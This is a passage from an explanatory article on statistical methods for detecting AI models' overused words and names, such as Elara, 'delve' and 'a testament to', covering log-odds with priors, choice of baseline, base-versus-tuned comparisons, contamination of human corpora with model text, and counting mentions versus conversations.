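| 272,600 human-written Reddit stories | 0.03 | about 37,000 |
| Fiction found in web data | 1.2 | about 1,000 |

The Reddit figure comes from only six occurrences in three stories. If another amateur author had published one story that mentioned an Elara six times, the ratio would have been about 19,000.

The figure of 85,513 shows that Gemma uses the name far more than people do, since even 855 occurrences per million is hundreds of times the rate in web fiction. It doesn't show exactly how many times more, or how many stories contain the name. The share of stories that contain it is easier to interpret. In Hamilton and Mimno's sample, 13.1% of the machine-written stories contained Elara, with about six mentions in each, compared with about one in 91,000 of the human Reddit stories, which were of similar length.

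### Log-odds with a prior

*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008), which studies how the language of political opponents differs, sets out a widely used remedy called log-odds with an informative Dirichlet prior. Before counting words in the two corpora, the analyst makes an assumption, called a prior, about how common each word is, and applies it by adding imaginary occurrences to the real ones. A Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about a set of shares that add up to one, such as the share of a text that each word makes up. The prior is "informative" because common words receive more imaginary occurrences than rare ones, in line with their frequency in some background text.

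Let y1 and y2 be a word's counts in the target and the baseline, and n1 and n2 the total number of words in each. Let a be the imaginary occurrences of the word and A the imaginary occurrences of all words together. The difference in log-odds, d, is:

d = ln[(y1 + a) / (n1 + A − y1 − a)] − ln[(y2 + a) / (n2 + A − y2 − a)]

Each fraction divides the occurrences of the word by the occurrences of all other words. As with the log ratio, a positive d means that the word is more common in the target. The approximate variance of d, which measures how uncertain the estimate is, depends only on the word's own counts:

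variance = 1 / (y1 + a) + 1 / (y2 + a)

The analyst then ranks words by a z-score, which is the difference divided by its standard error:

z = d / √variance

In an invented example, the target and the baseline each contain 1 million words, and the prior is equivalent to 1 million words of general English. The rare name "Quillon" occurs four times in the target and never in the baseline. Its background rate is 0.1 per million, so a = 0.1. The common word "whispered" occurs 900 times in the target and 300 times in the baseline. Its background rate is 350 per million, so a = 350.

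For "Quillon", d is ln(4.1/0.1), or 3.71. The variance is 1/4.1 + 1/0.1 = 10.24, which gives a z-score of 1.2. For "whispered", d is ln(1,250/650), or 0.65, but the variance is 1/1,250 + 1/650 = 0.0023, which gives a z-score of 13.5. Ranking by ratio would put "Quillon" first based on four occurrences, whereas ranking by z-score puts "whispered" far ahead.

Simple smoothing, which adds the same small number to every count, is less effective. Adding 1 gives "Quillon" a ratio of 5 and "whispered" a ratio of 3, so the rare name still ranks higher. The number added is also arbitrary, and changing it from 1 to 0.1 raises the ratio for "Quillon" to 41. Smoothing avoids division by zero but doesn't show how uncertain the ratio is.

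The prior can also hide a real fixation on a rare name. If "Ysolde" occurs 850 times in the target and never in the baseline, with a background rate of 0.1 per million, the evidence is overwhelming, but the z-score is only 2.9 because the baseline side of the variance is again 1/0.1. The variance approximation works badly when a count is this close to zero. One solution is to take the prior from the two corpora combined, so that a is the word's total count in both. The table compares the methods and includes Evert's cautious ratio, with the same correction for 50,000 words as in the goblin example.

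| | "Quillon" | "whispered" | "Ysolde" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Occurrences in target | 4 | 900 | 850 |
| Occurrences in baseline | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Ratio | undefined | 3 | undefined |
| Ratio after adding 1 to each count | 5 | 3 | 851 |
| z-score, prior from general English | 1.2 | 13.5 | 2.9 |
| z-score, prior from both corpora | 1.1 | 10.0 | 16.5 |
| Evert's cautious ratio | not significant | 2.2 | 58 |

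The combined prior ranks words sensibly, but because it includes the habit under study, it also pulls the estimated difference towards zero. For "Ysolde", d falls from 9.05 to 0.69, which corresponds to only a doubling. Analysts who use this prior should rank words by z-score and also report the raw rates.

### Characteristic phrases in 145,090 texts

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, applied the method to 145,090 posts and comments from a simulated social network. Five open models wrote the texts while playing personas taken from Moltbook, a real network for AI agents. For each model, Roytburg and Ippolito compared every two-word phrase with its frequency in the other four models' texts. They set the prior from the whole corpus. These were among the highest-ranked phrases, again without very common words:

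| Model | Characteristic phrases |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | merkle root, audit trail, zk snark, tamper evident |
| Qwen3-32B | let's build, let's make, here's twist, i'll draft |
| GLM-4-32B | beautifully captures, resonates deeply, aligns perfectly |
| Magistral-Small | ah user, alright listen, strikes chord, neon lights |
| Gemma-4-31B | you're just, stop trying, just fancy, fancy way |

No phrase stands out as an oddity that happened to occur four times, and most of the phrases suggest a tone. GLM-4's are full of praise for other posts, while Gemma's are dismissive of them. The gpt-oss phrases instead refer to Merkle roots and zk-SNARKs, which are cryptographic tools common in discussions of cryptocurrency. Roytburg and Ippolito note that these phrases partly reflect topic as well as style.

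The researchers rotated the personas among the models, so gpt-oss probably didn't play many more cryptocurrency enthusiasts than the others did. But the agents also read and answered one another's posts, and gpt-oss agents commented on other gpt-oss agents' posts 44% more often than random mixing would predict. One post about Merkle roots could therefore lead to many more mentions, which the z-score would count as independent evidence. Each agent published one post before the simulation began, so counting only those posts would remove this effect.

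The baseline also limits which phrases the ranking can detect. A phrase that all five models overused equally would score close to zero for each of them.

### Words that only one model family uses

In the most extreme case, a word occurs in only one model's output. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) reports many such words from 1.1 million poems by 16 open models. All the models answered the same prompts, which covered 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects, so differences in the prompts can't explain the results.

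Some of the words are misspellings or inventions. GPT-OSS wrote "a dimened room", probably meaning "dimmed", and Qwen models used "unrelentless" in 20 poems. Others are errors in the text or its processing. OLMo's "unwavsystem" seems to be "unwav'ring" with the word "system" in place of the apostrophe. The fragments "eting" and "oes" came from GPT-OSS poems that had split "fleeting" and "echoes" with dashes. Others are ordinary words, such as "initially", "remarkably" and "relatively", which only Gemma models used.

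All these words have an undefined ratio, but a word can have an undefined ratio and still be rare. The five Qwen models wrote about 350,000 poems in total, and "unrelentless" appears in roughly one in 18,000 of them. Gemma uses "plea" far more often, although the word's ratio is finite. It appears in 26% to 53% of Gemma's poems, depending on the size of the model, and in no more than 2% of the poems by any other model.

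Paech and colleagues gave words absent from the human corpus a separate quota. In their configuration for Gemma, the first list of words to suppress had 920 places for words found in the corpus and 80 for words absent from it. This keeps words with undefined ratios from filling the list, though the size of each quota is a matter of judgment.

### What a favourite name reveals

A story usually needs a named protagonist, so the model has to choose some name. Overuse of Elara shows that the model draws on few of the thousands of names available, not that it is interested in anyone or anything called Elara. To isolate this choice, Voss, in *AI Names*, asked Claude 100 times to name a spaceship pilot for a novel, with no story attached. Claude answered "Kira Voss" 31 times and "Kira Vance" 19 times. Each answer is reasonable alone, and the repetition is visible only across many conversations.

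A model interested in a subject would raise it where nothing called for it and have something to say about it. A favourite name carries much less content than a subject. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found in *The Ghost Couple* that Elena Vasquez, a default name for Claude, had appeared in AI-generated documents as a volcano expert, an astronaut, a thriller protagonist and a podcast host. The lighthouses in 51.2% of Hamilton and Mimno's stories are a harder case, because a setting shapes what a story is about. But the request to "write a story" left the setting as open as the name, so the lighthouses could also result from the model choosing from a few settings.

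A narrow choice can be measured without any human baseline. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, calculate the probability that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. With N characters in total and c characters for a given name, the formula is:

probability of a match = the sum, over all names, of c × (c − 1) / (N × (N − 1))

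This measure doesn't divide by a human rate, so a rare name can't inflate the result. For stories written without special instructions, the average across models was 7.3%, about the same as for a writer who picks every name at random from a list of 14.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues also told each model not to use its 20 most frequent names. The chance of a match fell to about 1.6%, but new favourites appeared. Gemma began to favour "Hemlock", and one Qwen model switched from "Elara" to "Zog". The researchers say the new names are as heavily concentrated as the old ones, but their own averages contradict this. Even so, the replacements fit a generally narrow choice of names better than a fixation on Elara in particular. The ban also made names less realistic. The share of characters in English stories whose first name appears in US records fell from 52% to 20%.

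### Why different models share the same names

The overlap between models is real, but it is smaller than lists of common names suggest. In Hamilton and Mimno's rates per million words, Gemini, GPT and OLMo each had a different favourite, and Claude rarely used any of the three names:

| Name | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
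| Mara | 48 | 1 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |

Favourite names also vary with the request and the model version. Brzozowski and Chung asked each model 30 times for short biographies of fictional experts. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, used the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers, and Sonnet 4.6 used it in 6%. They attribute the decline to deliberate suppression by Anthropic, but a change in training data could have had the same effect.

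Human fiction is an unlikely source for the name Elara because novelists and Reddit authors rarely use it. Brzozowski and Chung summarise other proposed sources, including a character called Elara Dorne in a *Star Wars* video game. Such a source might explain how the name entered a model's training data, but not why the model produces it more often than thousands of better-known names.

The best evidence comes from OLMo 3, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data. Hamilton and Mimno found Elara 1.2 times per million words in the fiction from OLMo's first stage of training, on web text, and 108 times per million in the fiction from the later stages. They also found that stories containing any of 11 words typical of machine-written fiction, such as Elara, Elias and lighthouse, made up 3.0% of the stories in the fine-tuning examples, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9%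 in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno think other developers probably trained on the same or similar collections, in which case their models could have picked up the same names, but outsiders can't check this for Claude, Gemini or GPT.

OLMo writes Elara about 60 times as often as the name appears even in its later training fiction, so something must also have amplified the names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues point to research in which raters preferred familiar text, which pushes a model towards its most typical output. That could explain why the choice of names narrows, but it doesn't explain Elara well, since few raters would have known the name. Hamilton and Mimno suggest instead that training steers models away from stories with adult content or copyrighted characters, leaving gentle tales about lighthouse keepers as the safe option, but they haven't tested this. Only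 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo's later training contain any of the 11 words, so a developer could retrain the model without those stories and see whether Elara disappears.

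## "Delve" and "a testament to": how the baseline decides the result

Changing the comparison text moved the ratio for Elara from about 1,000 to more than 24,000, but the models overused the name relative to every baseline. The choice of baseline more often changes whether a model appears to overuse ordinary expressions such as "delve" and "a testament to". A model may use "delve" more than novelists do, about as often as a rival chatbot does, and less than its own earlier version did. All three results can be correct because each compares the model with a different baseline.

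### Six baselines

| Baseline | What a higher rate in the target suggests | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General human text | The model uses the word more than people do overall | Genre and subject also change the rate |
| Human text of the same genre | The model uses it more than people writing the same kind of text | Few people write anything like a chatbot's replies |
| The same writers or journals before a date | Something changed after that date | Several things may have changed at once |
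| The base model | Later training added the habit | Many companies don't release their base models |
| An earlier version of the model | The habit is new or growing | Habits that both versions have disappear |
| Another model given the same prompts | The habit is particular to this model | Habits that both models have disappear |

Two reasonable human baselines can give very different ratios of model to human word use. *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) reports that ChatGPT used "delve" about 19 times as often as PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, about 15 times as often as Wikipedia, and only about 5 times as often as the preprint server arXiv. Reporting one of these ratios without naming the baseline gives readers very little information.

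The baseline also changes which words stand out. *The Influence of the Benchmark Corpus on Keyword Analysis* (Pojanapunya and Watson Todd, 2021) compared 400 research articles in applied linguistics with five baselines: other articles from the same field, articles from related fields such as psychology, science articles, transcripts of academic speech, and the British National Corpus, a large general collection. Each comparison produced a list of the top 100 words ranked by G2. Only three words were on all five lists, and any two lists shared, on average, fewer than half their words.

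Against academic speech, 13% of the keywords were prepositions, compared with at most 2.5% against the related fields, science or the general collection, because written articles use more prepositions than speech, whatever their subject. Against science articles, every word in the top 100 had a G2 score of at least 709.6, which no word reached against other applied linguistics articles. A cut-off that suits one baseline may therefore be useless with another.

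### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

For conversation logs, the most useful baseline is usually another model that answers the same prompts. The analyst sends a sample of users' opening prompts from the logs to the second model, with the same system prompt, and compares each reply with the original. Subject, genre, language and the user's wording are then the same on both sides. No human corpus offers this, because nobody has written replies to those prompts.

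The analyst should also keep the replies in pairs. These invented counts show how often two models used the word "quietly" in replies to 10,000 prompts.

| | Model B used it | Model B did not |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model A used it | 40 | 180 |
| Model A did not | 60 | 9,720 |

Model A used the word in 220 replies (2.2%) and model B in 100 (1.0%). The 40 prompts for which both used it probably include many that called for it, such as a request for a poem about snow. They say nothing about a difference between the models, and neither do the 9,720 for which neither used it. That leaves 240 prompts for which only one model used the word. If the models were equally fond of it, these should split about evenly. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired data, squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

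(180 − 60)² / (180 + 60) = 60

The 5% cut-off is 3.84, as it was for G2, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. The pairing also gives the analyst 180 replies to read, each alongside an answer to the same prompt that does not use the word.

To make the comparison fairer, the analyst can run model A twice on the same prompts to measure how much its replies vary because of random word choice alone. If one model writes longer replies, the analyst can also compare fixed-length windows. Later turns are harder to use than opening prompts because, if model B continues a conversation that model A began, it may pick up vocabulary from A's earlier replies, which makes the two models look more alike than they are.

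The main weakness is that shared habits cancel out, as in the ranking of phrases from five models on a simulated social network. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) gives an idea of how much models share. Juzek ranked English words by how far each model overused them compared with human news text, then correlated the rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. GPT-4.1-mini's ranking correlated at 0.85 with that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku but only 0.46 with that of Google's Gemini. Someone studying a GPT model would therefore find more habits by comparing it with Gemini than with Haiku. Comparing it with an earlier GPT model would usually reveal even fewer than Haiku, since the correlations with four older versions were between 0.86 and 0.96.

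Using several models from different companies reduces the problem, but it can't reveal a habit that all of them share. To find such a habit, the analyst needs text written by people.

### "Delve" and the years before ChatGPT

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, used earlier years as their baseline. They recorded which words appeared in each of 15.1 million English abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. The method follows excess mortality studies, which compare deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years.

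For each word, they drew a straight line through its frequency in 2021 and 2022 and extended it to 2024. For example, if 1.0% of abstracts contained a word in 2021 and 1.1% in 2022, the expected figure for 2024 is 1.3%. They left out 2023 because researchers might already have been using ChatGPT that year. They then compared the observed frequency with the expected one using both the ratio, which highlights rare words, and the gap in percentage points, which highlights common ones.

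| Word | Ratio to expected frequency | | Word | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| delves | 28.0 | | potential | 5.2 |
| underscores | 13.8 | | findings | 4.1 |
| showcasing | 10.7 | | crucial | 3.7 |

New words and subjects enter medicine every year, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same analysis on earlier years. "Zika" reached 40 times its expected frequency in 2017, a higher ratio than that of "delves". But 2024 stood out for the number and kind of words. The researchers counted 454 words with a marked excess, compared with 190 in 2021, at the height of the pandemic. The pandemic words were nearly all about the subject, such as "respiratory", whereas 379 of the 2024 words were matters of style, such as "showcasing", which a new disease can't explain. Two thirds of these style words were verbs.

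The gaps also give a minimum for how many abstracts models helped write. If 5.2 percentage points more abstracts contain "potential" than expected, and models are the cause, models must have processed at least 5.2% of all abstracts. Combining words raises this minimum, because an abstract without "potential" may contain "delves". A set of 291 less common style words gave 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common ones gave 13.4%. The published estimate, that models processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, is the average of the two.

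This estimate is about researchers' use of chatbots, and it can't be turned into a measure of how strong a chatbot's habit is. The gap for a word depends on two unknowns:

gap = share of abstracts processed × (word's frequency in processed abstracts − its expected frequency)

The 5.2-point gap for "potential" could mean that models processed 13.5% of abstracts and raised the word's frequency in them by 38.5 points, or just as well that they processed 52% and raised it by 10 points. Some of the gap may also come from people who picked up the word by reading model-written text. Kobak and colleagues can't separate these people from writers who used a model, but they expect the effect of such reading to be much smaller.

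The result also depends on how past usage sets the baseline. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* reports that the rate of "delves" in scientific abstracts rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024, a 68-fold increase. Kobak and colleagues' ratio of 28 is less than half that, partly because they counted abstracts containing the word instead of occurrences. Their projection also accounts for any rise already under way before ChatGPT, while a direct comparison with 2020 includes that rise in the total increase.

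A projection can be wrong without anyone noticing, so it helps to test it on years when the true excess is zero. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, did this with 398,296 abstracts. At first, the method showed some words at 30 times their expected frequency in a year before ChatGPT, because the mix of journals and the headings used in abstracts had changed. After correcting for both, Lee still found false excesses of 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points for single words. The excess for the Korean verb for "suggest" was far larger, as the verb appeared in 21.4% of abstracts in 2026, against an expected 5.3%.

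### Base model, tuned model and human text

Comparing a model's output with older text or with another company's model cannot show where in training a habit arose. Juzek and Ward identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", whose rise in scientific abstracts probably came from the use of models. They looked for why models favour these words and found no evidence that model design, training algorithms or the original training text was responsible. Their tests were consistent with a role for human feedback, the training stage that uses people's choices between pairs of answers.

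In a second paper, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) examined that stage by comparing a base model with its tuned version. They had both versions of Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta, continue the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did. It also used all but one of these significantly more often than people had in the abstracts' real second halves.

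"Nuanced" had the largest relative increase, more than 8,300%, from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words. The lower rate represents only one or two occurrences in the base model's 2.3 million words, so the percentage has the same weakness as Elara's ratio. The list also includes "radar", which increased by about 2,600%. Several of the abstracts were about radar, and the tuned model's continuations stayed on that subject while the base model's did not. Because a base model's text is more likely to drift off topic, some words that seem characteristic of a tuned model are more frequent only because they are relevant to the topic.

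In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) compared human writing with text from the base and tuned versions of six open model families: Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi. They split 42,000 biomedical abstracts from 2012 to 2021, each at the sentence boundary nearest its middle, gave the first half to both versions of a model, and kept the second half as the human continuation. They then removed comments such as "Certainly, here is", reduced words to their dictionary forms, and checked whether each word occurred in a 50-word window from each continuation.

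The first of their two measures, the Lexical Alignment Score (LAS), is the share of a model's windows that contain a word minus the share of human windows that do. If "crucial" appears in 18% of the model's windows and 10% of the human ones, its LAS is 0.08. The score measures how much more widely the model uses the word, but doesn't identify the cause of the difference.

The Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS) adds the base model. With H, B and T for the shares of human, base-model and tuned-model windows that contain the word, the formula is:

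TPS = the smaller of (T − H) and (T − B), minus (B − H) if the base model already exceeds the human share

The score is positive only if the tuned model uses the word more than both people and the base model do. The invented examples below keep the human and tuned-model shares fixed and vary the base model's share.

| Human | Base model | Tuned model | LAS of tuned model | TPS |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
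| 10% | 8% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 12% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 15% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 18% | 20% | 0.10 | −0.06 |

In the third row, later training added 5 of the 10 points of excess, yet the score is zero. When the base model already overuses a word, the formula subtracts that excess twice, once through T − B and again at the end. A clearly positive TPS is therefore good evidence that later training increased the use of a word, but a zero doesn't show that later training had no effect.

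These are average scores across the six families. Where a word is missing from a published list, the table gives the lowest score on that list as an upper limit.

| Word | LAS of base models | LAS of tuned models | TPS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| result | 0.132 | at most 0.044 | at most 0.052 |
| suggest | 0.096 | 0.093 | at most 0.052 |
| furthermore | at most 0.021 | 0.077 | 0.075 |
| additionally | at most 0.021 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
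| highlight | at most 0.021 | 0.059 | 0.057 |
| crucial | at most 0.021 | 0.053 | 0.052 |

Tuned models overuse both "suggest" and "furthermore" relative to human text, but the base models already overused "suggest", while nearly all the excess of "furthermore" appeared after tuning. An analyst with only human text as a baseline would put the two words in the same category. Tuning also removed most of the base models' excess of "result", so it can reduce overuse as well as add it.

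"Delve" doesn't appear among the top words on either measure. Both subtract one share from another, which favours common words. If a word rose from 0.01% of windows to 1%, it would be a hundred times as widespread but would score less than 0.01. The highest-ranked items are "to" and "these". Juzek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest ratios for finding rarer words, so an analyst looking for another "delve" or "goblin" should use ratios.

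### How firmly this points to human preferences

The results are strong evidence that much of the overuse arises after the base model, but much weaker evidence about which later stage causes it. *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026), a companion paper on the same six model families, states that the TPS can't separate fine-tuning on sample conversations from training on preferences. The paper uses "preference learning" for everything that follows the first stage of training, so the measure's name implies a more specific cause than the data can show.

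The size of the shift also differed between model families. Ming and colleagues scored whole collections of text by how heavily they used words with a high TPS. Falcon's tuned model scored 1.73 times as high as its base model, and Llama's scored 1.19 times as high. The companies used different examples and preference data, and either could explain the difference.

Some of the difference between the base and tuned models may also come from their prompts. The base models received only the first half of the abstract, while the tuned models also received a message asking them to reply with a continuation and nothing else. OLMo's published training data could help separate the effects of the training stages. Juzek and colleagues recommend checking whether the overused words are common in the fine-tuning examples, in the preferred answers, or in both.

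Juzek and Ward instead tested whether people prefer text containing these words. They had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and removed any that contained one of the 21 well-known words, so that raters would not react to "delve" itself. They scored each remaining version by how many words typical of the tuned model it contained, giving more weight to words whose use had increased more. They then chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version scored high and the other low.

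The researchers recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Each person compared 20 of the pairs. Excluding participants who failed attention checks, answered too fast or stopped early left 213 people and 4,039 ratings. The raters chose the version with more of the tuned model's words 52.4% of the time.

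A preference this small could still matter, because training may use a very large number of comparisons and could reinforce a slight advantage. It is less certain that the experiment establishes even a small preference. Juzek and Ward report a significant result from a chi-square test, but that test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20 and each pair received more than 100. Their regression, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, gives the same 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, but the reported significance test compares this figure with zero instead of 50%. The lead over an even split is about 1.5 standard errors. If raters had no preference, a lead at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 13% of the time.

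Raters chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this difference only after collecting the data, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment. Perhaps raters like such words until one becomes conspicuous. If so, their dislike of "nuanced" would make it harder to explain why tuned models use it so much.

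Llama wrote both versions in each pair, and they may have differed in sentence structure as well as vocabulary. No one trained a model on the ratings to see whether its vocabulary changed. The experiment makes human preference a plausible cause of the overuse, but the case is weaker than the one for the goblins, where OpenAI could examine the reward itself.

### "A testament to" in a matched corpus

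A model's habits in scientific abstracts may not extend to letters or news. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* offers a broader comparison. Its English part, AI-Brown, copies the design of BE21, a collection of 500 British texts in many genres that Paul Baker compiled in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each model was given the first 500 words of a text and continued it, and its continuation was compared with the remaining 1,500 or so words of the original.

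"Testament to" occurs 222 times per million words in AI-Brown and 7 times per million in the human texts, a ratio of about 32. The human corpus has only about a million words, so its rate is based on about seven occurrences, and the true ratio could easily be half or twice as large. Genre can't explain even half that ratio, because the two corpora cover the same genres in the same proportions. The tuned models used the phrase despite instructions to continue the original author's text "in the same manner and style".

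Base models rarely use the phrase. One of them, OpenAI's davinci-002, is especially useful for comparison with tuned models because its training data ends in June 2021 and so can't contain anything ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI withdrew the model in early 2025, but its continuations remain in the corpus.

The matched design has a limitation for studying logs. The tuned models needed an instruction to continue the text, because without one they tended to summarise it or comment on it, as they would for a user. AI-Brown therefore shows how chatbots write when asked to imitate people, and a phrase could be more or less common in their ordinary replies.

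Juzek used the same approach to find out whether the habits are limited to English. He gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in each of 34 languages and compared its endings with the real ones. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 endings and journalists used it in 16. Verbs meaning "emphasize", "stress" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused content words in 24 of the 34 languages, including Finnish, Turkish and Chinese.

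A search for the English word "emphasize" would miss this pattern in a multilingual log. An analyst who finds a fixation in English should look for the word's equivalents in other languages before calling the fixation a quirk of English training data. Juzek suggests that the models may learn a preference mainly from English feedback and carry it into other languages, but his data can't show whether they do.

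### When the human baseline contains model text

Juzek also tracked how often each language's 20 most overused words appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while that of comparison words fell by 4.5%. This suggests that recent news is no longer a clean sample of human writing. It doesn't prove that journalists were using chatbots, because the words became rarer in eight languages and the mix of news sites may have changed.

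The problem is larger on the web as a whole. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on almost half a million English web pages. Of the pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. The program also flagged about 1% of pages from 2021, before ChatGPT, so false alarms can explain only a small part of the 10%. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was more than a third, but that figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which Pew Research Center puts at 10% to 15% of the total.

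The vocabulary of these newer pages has changed too. Bestvater and colleagues counted 27 words and phrases typical of models, among them "delve", "testament" and "pivotal". The combined rate of these terms rose from 11.94 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26.02 in 2026, an increase of 118%. Most of that rise had happened by the second half of 2023, when the rate was already 21.42. With that period as the baseline, the increase is 21%.

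Suppose a chatbot uses these words 60 times per 10,000. That is 5.0 times the rate in the pages from early 2023, but only 2.3 times the rate in the 2026 pages. An analyst who updated the baseline every year might mistake the words' growing use on the web for a decline in the chatbot's use of them.

A short calculation shows how much a baseline of this kind can hide. Let R be the true ratio between the model's rate and the human rate, and s the share of the baseline that models wrote. If the model-written part uses the word as often as the model under study, then:

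measured ratio = R / (1 − s + s × R)

| True ratio | Measured ratio, 10% model text | Measured ratio, 35% model text |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 32 ("testament to") | 7.8 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.9 |

If models wrote a share s of the baseline, the measured ratio can't exceed 1/s, however extreme the habit. That limit is 10 if models wrote a tenth of the baseline and about 2.9 if they wrote 35%. Large differences shrink the most, so a ranking by ratio can no longer separate a strong habit from an enormous one. This affects only habits shared by the models that wrote part of the baseline. A new quirk of a single model, such as the goblins, would hardly appear in the baseline at first, so it would still stand out.

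Base models have the same problem if their training text includes recent web pages, because many of those pages contain chatbot output. A new base model may already write "a testament to", in which case comparing it with the tuned version would show little change, and the TPS would subtract the base model's excess twice.

The usual baseline is human text from before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This works well for expressions such as "a testament to", which people used long before then. It works less well for topics, because a 2021 corpus contains nothing about later events, products or people, so each of them would look like a fixation. The frequency of ordinary words also changes over time, and a linear projection from two earlier years becomes less reliable the further it extends.

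Newer human text can also mislead in the opposite direction. Lee cites research showing that "delve" became rarer in abstracts after people began to discuss it as a sign of ChatGPT, while less famous markers kept rising. Writers may have deleted it from model-drafted text. A baseline from those years would look free of model writing if checked only for "delve", even though it still contained other words typical of models.

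## Claude's favourite philosophers: many mentions or many conversations

A word like "delve" usually appears once in a text, so the number of uses rises with the number of texts that contain it. But people's names tend to recur, and a conversation that mentions a philosopher at all often mentions him ten times. Checking the report that Claude Mythos Preview is fond of Mark Fisher therefore requires counting conversations as well as mentions.

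### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic described the habit in two paragraphs near the end of the model's system card. The model brought up Fisher in several unrelated conversations, and when someone asked it to say more about him, it gave replies like "I was hoping you'd ask about Fisher". Fisher wrote mostly about capitalism, depression and the sense that the future has been cancelled, and his best-known book is *Capitalist Realism* (2009).

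Three kinds of evidence point to Thomas Nagel. His name recurred in the model's writing. It also came up in a preference test, when the model had to choose between two tasks and picked designing an immersive art experience about an animal's senses over designing a cheap water filter. Its reasoning mentioned Nagel, whose 1974 essay "What is it like to be a bat?" is about the same subject. Researchers also found his name during discussions of consciousness and experience when they used activation verbalizers, tools that put a model's internal activity into words.

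Anthropic gave no counts or baseline for either name, though it estimated rates for other oddities in the same card. It put "answer thrashing", in which the model repeatedly writes a different word from the one it intends, at about 0.01% of training transcripts. The philosophers appear in a chapter of impressions, for which staff contributed outputs they found striking or amusing, so the passage is not a measurement.

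Choosing examples in this way will usually turn up some favourite. Suppose the model has no favourites, and testers hold enough conversations for each of 200 well-known thinkers to come up in one conversation on average. By chance, about four of the 200 will still come up in four or more conversations. Those four did come up unusually often in this sample, but a new sample would probably produce different names.

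Conversations described as "unrelated" could also still have had something to do with Fisher. The word most naturally means that they had nothing to do with one another, which would be true if one was about capitalism and another about nostalgia in pop music, both of which Fisher wrote about.

The day after publication, Anthropic removed a quotation from this part of the card because it came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The company did not identify the quotation, which may have had nothing to do with philosophers. But the mistake shows how easily an anecdote can be attributed to the wrong model, and it makes Opus 4.6 an obvious comparison.

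### Why one mention leads to another

If words were independent, as G2 assumes, a conversation that had already mentioned Fisher would be no more likely than any other to mention him next.

In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, Church tested this assumption on news stories from the Associated Press. He split each story in half and checked whether a word in the first half appeared again in the second. The table shows his results for 1990. "Noriega" is Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian ruler whom the United States had just overthrown.

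| Word | In the second half, if it was in the first | In the second half, if it was not in the first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Noriega | 71% | 0.26% |
| Kennedy | 27% | 0.91% |
| John | 18% | 5.9% |
| except | 4.9% | 1.6% |

"Kennedy" and "except" were about equally common overall, but "Kennedy" was far more likely to recur within a story. Distinctive surnames had the strongest tendency to repeat, and ordinary first names and grammatical words had a much weaker one. Church put the chance that a story mentions Noriega at about 0.006. If mentions were independent, the chance of two would be 0.006 squared, or 0.000036. The actual chance was about three quarters of 0.006, or 0.0045, which is 125 times as high.

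A rule based on frequency can't screen out such words. In *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora Using Inter-Arrival Times and Bootstrapping*, Lijffijt et al. found that words range from very clustered to evenly spread whatever their frequency, and that traditional tests therefore produce many false positives.

Conversations with a chatbot probably make the clustering worse, because the user can respond to the name. Anthropic describes people asking the model to elaborate on Fisher, and the model can hardly answer them without naming him several more times. Those later mentions reflect the tester's curiosity as much as the model's habit. Only the first mention in each conversation bears on whether the model raises Fisher unprompted.

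### The same 60 mentions in three conversations or in 55

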